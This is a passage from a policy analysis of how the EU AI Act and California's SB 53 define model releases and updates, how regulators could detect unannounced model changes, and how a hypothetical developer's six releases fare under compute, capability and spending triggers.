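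A company can try out a new version on a share of its users by sending it some of their requests and comparing the results with the current version's. A trial on 1% of a service with a billion users would reach ten million people. The company wants to evaluate the model, but most of the users want help with their work, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose purpose matters. In the EU, if the product is a high-risk system, such a trial can also raise the question of whether the new version counts as a substantial modification.

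A private preview reaches far fewer people, but the EU's definition of supply has no minimum number of customers. Customers may also start by evaluating the model and end up relying on it every day. In California, the exclusion should stop applying at that point, although both companies might fail to notice.

CERRE warns that treating every outside test as a release would burden providers and discourage tests that find problems before a wider launch, but it accepts that a very generous exemption would undermine the Act. The EU could let providers test general-purpose models externally without counting the test as a release, provided they cap the number of users, set a fixed end date and send the AI Office a short notice. A preview that exceeded either limit would count as a release. Without a time limit, a preview can last for a model's whole commercial life, as Gemini 3 Pro's did.

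### The Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 disputes

Disputes in 2025 over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much a label can matter when reporting is voluntary. Google released the model in March as "experimental" and soon opened it to free users of its Gemini app, without a model card describing its safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a public commitment to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

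OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a separate system card. OpenAI's head of safety systems later added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and wasn't more intelligent than o3.

Under SB 53 today, calling a model experimental doesn't exempt it if people mainly use it for ordinary tasks. It also doesn't matter whether the company sells a better model, because the law defines a frontier model by its training compute. But California still wouldn't require a report for GPT-4.1 if its training compute was below the threshold, and OpenAI hasn't published how much it used.

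Google has since published safety information for a model it still labeled a preview. Pistillo cites a model card and a safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025.

### Updates under an unchanged name

Developers also change models that are already on sale. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, warns that providers don't always publish a record of these changes. In its example, a travel assistant has been told to list non-stop flights first but sometimes fails to do so after an unannounced update. The software reports no error, and the company notices only weeks later, when customer satisfaction falls. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that detecting an unannounced change can take from a day to several weeks.

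Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou measured such a change in 2023. They asked GPT-4 in March and again in June whether certain numbers were prime, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. OpenAI had introduced a newer version under the same name. Accuracy fell partly because the newer version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, so the result doesn't prove that it had become much worse at mathematics.

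A model's behavior can change without the developer intending it. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting.

Regulators face the same difficulty. Developers often offer fixed versions under dated names, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that regulators who assess a model once tend to assume that the service stays the same. Outsiders rarely check whether it does. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that an outside tester may not know which model answered a particular request. This can happen with Claude Fable 5, which passes some sensitive queries to an older model.

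The EU's code of practice and SB 53 cover some unannounced updates, but the developer decides which ones, and nobody can challenge a decision about an update they don't know exists.

### How a regulator could notice a change

A *version identifier* is a code that changes whenever the product does. To be useful here, it would have to cover the weights, system prompt, safeguards and default thinking time. The developer could attach it to every response, which would let a customer or regulator see that Tuesday's model was different from Monday's, even if both had the same name.

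The identifier wouldn't show what had changed, so the developer would also need to keep a dated log. OpenAI's public release notes already record some changes, such as its cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time. The law could also require the log to include the reason for each change, the tests the developer ran and its decision on whether the change was substantial. The developer could send sensitive entries, such as a fix for a newly found way around a safeguard, only to the regulator.

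A developer could leave the identifier unchanged by mistake or on purpose, so outside checks would still be necessary. One method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, which tend to shift slightly when the weights change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares them across repeated requests, because even an unchanged model doesn't always return identical ones. But only 23% of the services its researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them. A law could require developers to give regulators access to these probabilities.

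*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a statistical test to judge whether a model's weights have changed, from the position of an ordinary user who can't see inside the model. The test has to be cheap enough to repeat across many services, and it must rarely raise a false alarm. If a regulator checked 200 services every day with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would have to investigate about two false alarms a day.

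These methods can show that something changed, but the regulator has to retest the model to find out whether the change matters. *AI Assurance* recommends running a fixed set of prompts continuously and raising an alert when scores fall past a set limit. A safety regulator would also need an alert for rising scores, such as a sudden improvement on hacking tasks. The regulator should keep some of its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

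A register would give the regulator something to compare the results with. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of frontier models in July 2023. Before offering a model in the country, a developer would confidentially disclose the model's training compute, data and number of parameters, the tests the developer had run, and any known capabilities and risks. The model wouldn't have to meet a safety standard. New York's register covers developers, not their models.

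Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, and would face penalties if they didn't. Their software might check automatically each time it used the model. The government could then halt sales by suspending the registration, even if the developer was abroad. If each registry entry also listed the current version identifier, a buyer's software would detect an unregistered update immediately.

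Buyers can't check the registration of a model that nobody sells, and Hadfield leaves open whether companies should have to check registration for purely internal use. To cover unreleased models, the law would have to require developers to register them.

### The case for starting duties earlier

Starting every duty when training begins would be wasteful, because companies abandon some training runs and an assessment of a half-trained model may be out of date within days. A government file on unreleased models would also attract spies and competitors. Developers might respond to early duties by running fewer early tests with outsiders, which would make the released model less safe.

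Starting duties only at release becomes a bigger problem as internal models become more capable. GPT-4 spent six months inside OpenAI, longer than some 2026 models were available to the public. Release-based duties also give a company a reason to keep its best model for private use and sell only the products made with it. Kwon and Casper contrast this approach with the rules for nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and for drugs, whose makers must submit trial plans before testing begins.

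Different duties can start at different times. A short confidential notice at the start of a large training run takes little work, and the EU already requires one for models expected to cross its compute threshold. A risk assessment makes more sense when there is a model to test but staff don't yet rely on it. The public report can wait until release, since publishing details of an unreleased model could help attackers and would give customers little useful information.

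The hardest date to determine is when serious internal use begins. Kwon and Casper observe that a model may go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. Lawmakers could replace the word "extensively" with events that a company can record, such as giving a model permission to change production code or start training runs, or giving more than 100 employees access to it. The permission test matters more, because a dozen researchers, too few to meet the employee threshold, could let a model do most of the work of building its successor.

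## One sequence of releases tested against each design

This section uses a hypothetical developer to show how the rules interact. It has $2 billion in annual revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. The developer makes releases A to E, and an outside firm with $40 million in revenue makes F from A's published weights.

| Release | How its maker built it | Total training compute (FLOP) |
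|---|---|---|
| A | Trained from scratch; open weights; on the EU market in June 2025 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| B | A plus 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning; far more capable | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| C | Distilled from B into new weights | 8 × 10^24 |
| D | Newly pre-trained; beats B | 9 × 10^25 |
| E | D unchanged, in new agent software with more inference compute | 9 × 10^25 |
| F | A plus 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning by the outside firm | 1.5 × 10^26 |

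Suppose the two companies release B to F in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, and offer every model in both the EU and California. C's total includes the computation B used to write C's training text.

The EU's capability trigger has no specified tests yet, so the comparison uses a hypothetical law instead. This law covers any model, or product built on one, that completes at least half of a fixed set of 100 hacking tasks. A completes 30 tasks, B 60, D 65 and E 80. C averages 48, and nobody has tested F. For the spending trigger, the comparison uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft, which covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general AI research.

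### Which rules cover which releases

"Covered" means the release's maker has duties for it under that rule, even if the deadline has not yet arrived. The column for the same-model and one-third rules shows only whether the maker has duties because of the release's link to an earlier model. A and D each began with a new pre-training run, so they are "not covered" in that column.

| Release | EU systemic-risk presumption | EU same-model and one-third rules | SB 53 | Capability trigger | $1 billion spending trigger |
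|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| B | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| C | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Covered |
| D | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| E | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| F | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered |

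Only B falls under every rule, and no rule covers all six releases.

### B and D: opposite results in Europe and California

The EU treats B as a later version of A. Because A was on the market before August 2, 2025, B appears to share A's deadline of August 2, 2027. The developer could therefore sell B in Europe for a year or more before the systemic-risk duties applied to it.

The extension covers only the rules for models. The same article of the amended AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gave providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video until December 2, 2026 to start marking the output as artificial. That deadline would have applied to the provider of a chatbot running on A.

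D comes from a new pre-training run, so its developer must comply with the EU rules immediately. But D isn't a frontier model under California law, because its training compute is 10% below the threshold. The developer is still a large frontier developer because it trained A and B, but it has no reporting duties for D.

Until August 2027, B has immediate duties only in California and D has them only in the EU, although D is the better model and the same company sells both. California's threshold of 10^26 operations misses models like D. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research identifies that figure as the point where models become especially likely to pose catastrophic risks. Supporters of SB 1047, which used the same figure, mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

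D could still come under SB 53 later if the developer gave it the same amount of reinforcement learning that turned A into B, which would bring its total training compute to 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

E has the same weights as D, so it gets the same results under both compute thresholds. In the EU, the developer must keep assessing the model's risks and might have to do a new assessment because of E's better software and longer thinking. In California, no amount of inference compute would make E a frontier model.

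Under SB 53, the developer's safety framework must cover B, but B needs a transparency report only if it is a new or "substantially modified" model under the developer's own criterion. B qualifies if the criterion is a large gain in test scores, since its score doubled from 30 to 60, but not if the criterion is additional training worth a quarter of the original compute, since its reinforcement learning used only 17%. SB 53 didn't require a transparency report for A either, because the developer released A before the law took effect. So under the compute criterion, the developer could sell both models without publishing a transparency report for either.

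### C: a choice between two advantages

C is below both compute thresholds, so its status under EU law depends on whether it is a new model or a version of A. Either answer has an advantage for the developer, but the developer can't have both.

If C is a new model, the systemic-risk duties apply only if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as documentation and a copyright policy, apply immediately. If C is a version of A, its duties need not be met until August 2027, but they then include the systemic-risk duties.

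A developer that planned to retire C by mid-2027 would prefer to call it a version of A, because it might then never have to comply, while one that planned to sell C for years would prefer to call it a new model. How the developer trained C should settle the question, and C's new weights suggest that it is a new model, but the European Commission's guidelines leave the answer open to dispute. The Commission could require every provider of a distilled model to state at release which pre-training run the model belongs to, and hold the provider to that answer.

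### F: a modified model that may have no responsible developer

The outside firm's fine-tuning used a quarter of A's training compute. That is below the EU's one-third threshold, which for A is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the firm is probably not a provider. F's total compute is 15 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the resulting duties apply only to providers, so they probably don't bind the firm.

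The firm can be sure of this only if it knows or can estimate A's training compute. Otherwise, the fallback limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies. The firm has used about nine times that much compute, so it would have to carry out a full systemic-risk assessment.

If the firm makes a mistake, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this firm the limit is €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. The firm could point to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which presents the one-third compute threshold as the actual test. But the guidelines call the threshold only an indication, so the Commission could still argue that the fine-tuning had changed A significantly.

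If the firm isn't a provider, the EU relies on A's developer to anticipate modifications like this one in its own risk assessment. But A's developer has until August 2027 to comply. Until then, the EU rules may not require anyone to assess F's systemic risks.

The result under California law depends on two definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53. F itself is almost certainly a frontier model, because its total training compute includes A's original training run and the definition doesn't require one company to have done all the training.

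It is less clear whether the firm is a *frontier developer*, because that definition might not count the operations in A's original training run toward the firm's total. The firm itself used only 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold.

Excluding the firm fits the wording better. If training any frontier model were enough, the statute would hardly need to mention how much computing power the person used, although those words could still serve to cover developers whose training runs are unfinished. Covering the firm would also mean that anyone who fine-tuned A for an afternoon became a frontier developer, because A was already above 10^26 operations. The legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, so a court would probably avoid that reading.

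F would then be a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it. A's developer has to report incidents involving "its frontier models", which would not include F because F belongs to another firm. If a court decided that the law did cover that firm, the firm would have only the duties of a smaller frontier developer because its revenue is low.

### How the developer could respond to each rule

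The developer has more reason to avoid the EU rules than California's. An EU fine could reach 3% of its revenue, which is $60 million, while California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The costs below are based on an assumed price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations.

**The EU presumption.** The developer could offer European customers only C, which cost about $8 million in compute. C completes 48 of the hacking tasks instead of 65, and is probably worse at ordinary programming too. The Commission could also designate C.

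The developer could also keep D out of the EU. The guidelines let a developer avoid becoming the provider if it excludes use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". A company that built D into a product and sold it there would become D's provider instead. The developer would lose European sales of D but could still sell it elsewhere.

If the company used D only internally, it would give up all sales of D and might still be covered by the AI Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies can't assume the Act doesn't apply to a model they keep in-house.

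**The EU same-model rule.** The developer could keep the later deadline by continuing to train A until August 2027 and postponing D. This would save some compliance work, but the developer would still be selling B, even though D was better and took less compute to train. A competitor with a model like D could take the developer's customers.

**SB 53** is the easiest rule to escape. The developer already has a strong model below the threshold and needs only to keep D's later training under 10^25 operations. Doing so would mean giving up at least half of the reinforcement learning that B received. The developer could replace some of the lost ability with inference compute, as it did with E, but it would pay for that compute every time someone used the product.

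Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute thresholds to encourage this kind of planning. Regulators might then have to audit training runs, which would be expensive for both sides and do little for safety.

**The capability trigger.** A developer's easiest response to this trigger is to avoid testing, or to test with poor tools and few attempts. The developer would then know less about its own products and have less evidence to show to customers or a court. Even if the developer acts in good faith, a single test would put C below 50 tasks about six times in ten, assuming its true average is 48 and chance affects each result.

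**The spending trigger.** Cutting training runs would barely help the developer get under the spending threshold. The compute for A to D cost about $238 million in total, so even if the developer had cancelled all four runs in one year, it would still have spent almost $2.8 billion on research. It would have to split into at least three companies, or four to leave some room for growth. Subsidiaries under common control shouldn't be enough if regulators treat them as one company. Companies with separate owners might be, but they could no longer freely share chips and unpublished methods. Each could still afford to train a model the size of A.

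### Pairs of rules that close each other's gaps

The table shows what happens if a release needs to fall under only one rule in each pair. "EU rules" means the presumption together with the same-model and one-third rules.

| Pair | Covered | Disputed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules and SB 53 | A, B, D, E | C, F | None |
| SB 53 and the capability trigger | A, B, D, E | C, F | None |
| EU rules and the spending trigger | A, B, C, D, E | None | F |
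| SB 53 and the spending trigger | A, B, C, D, E | F | None |
| Capability and spending triggers | A, B, C, D, E | F | None |

A company that sells in both the EU and California is already subject to both the EU rules and SB 53. The main benefit of having both is timing, because if California requires a transparency report for B, EU officials can read it long before B's European deadline. California benefits less, because the developer's detailed report on D goes to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. Having a second compute threshold also helps little with C.

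Capability and spending triggers work better together because each helps with the other's main weakness. Once a developer's spending brings it under the law, the law can require it to test every release, including C. The test results show which releases need stronger safeguards, so the developer doesn't have to treat A and E alike. This works only if the company's spending triggers the testing requirement. If the two triggers applied separately, the developer would still have a reason to avoid a bad result.

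It also matters whether a law requires two conditions or either one. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both kinds of law. Suppose the conditions are having trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spending more than $1 billion a year. A to E come from a company that meets both, so either kind of law could cover them. A law that required both would leave out F, because the outside firm spends far too little, but a law that required only one might cover F, depending on whether A's original training counts as the firm's.

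No pair in the table definitely covers F. The spending trigger misses it because its maker is small, SB 53 is unclear about inherited compute, and the capability trigger depends on a test that nobody has run. A legislature could fill this gap with a narrow rule for companies that modify large open models. For example, the law could require anyone who adds more than 10^25 operations to a model already above 10^26 to run a short set of dangerous-capability tests before release. That much training costs about $10 million, so the rule would cover F's maker but not someone who fine-tunes A for an afternoon.

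Together, this duty and the spending trigger would cover all six releases. They would still not cover someone who removed A's safeguards with a few hours of training, so before publishing the weights, A's developer would need to test how easily others could do that.
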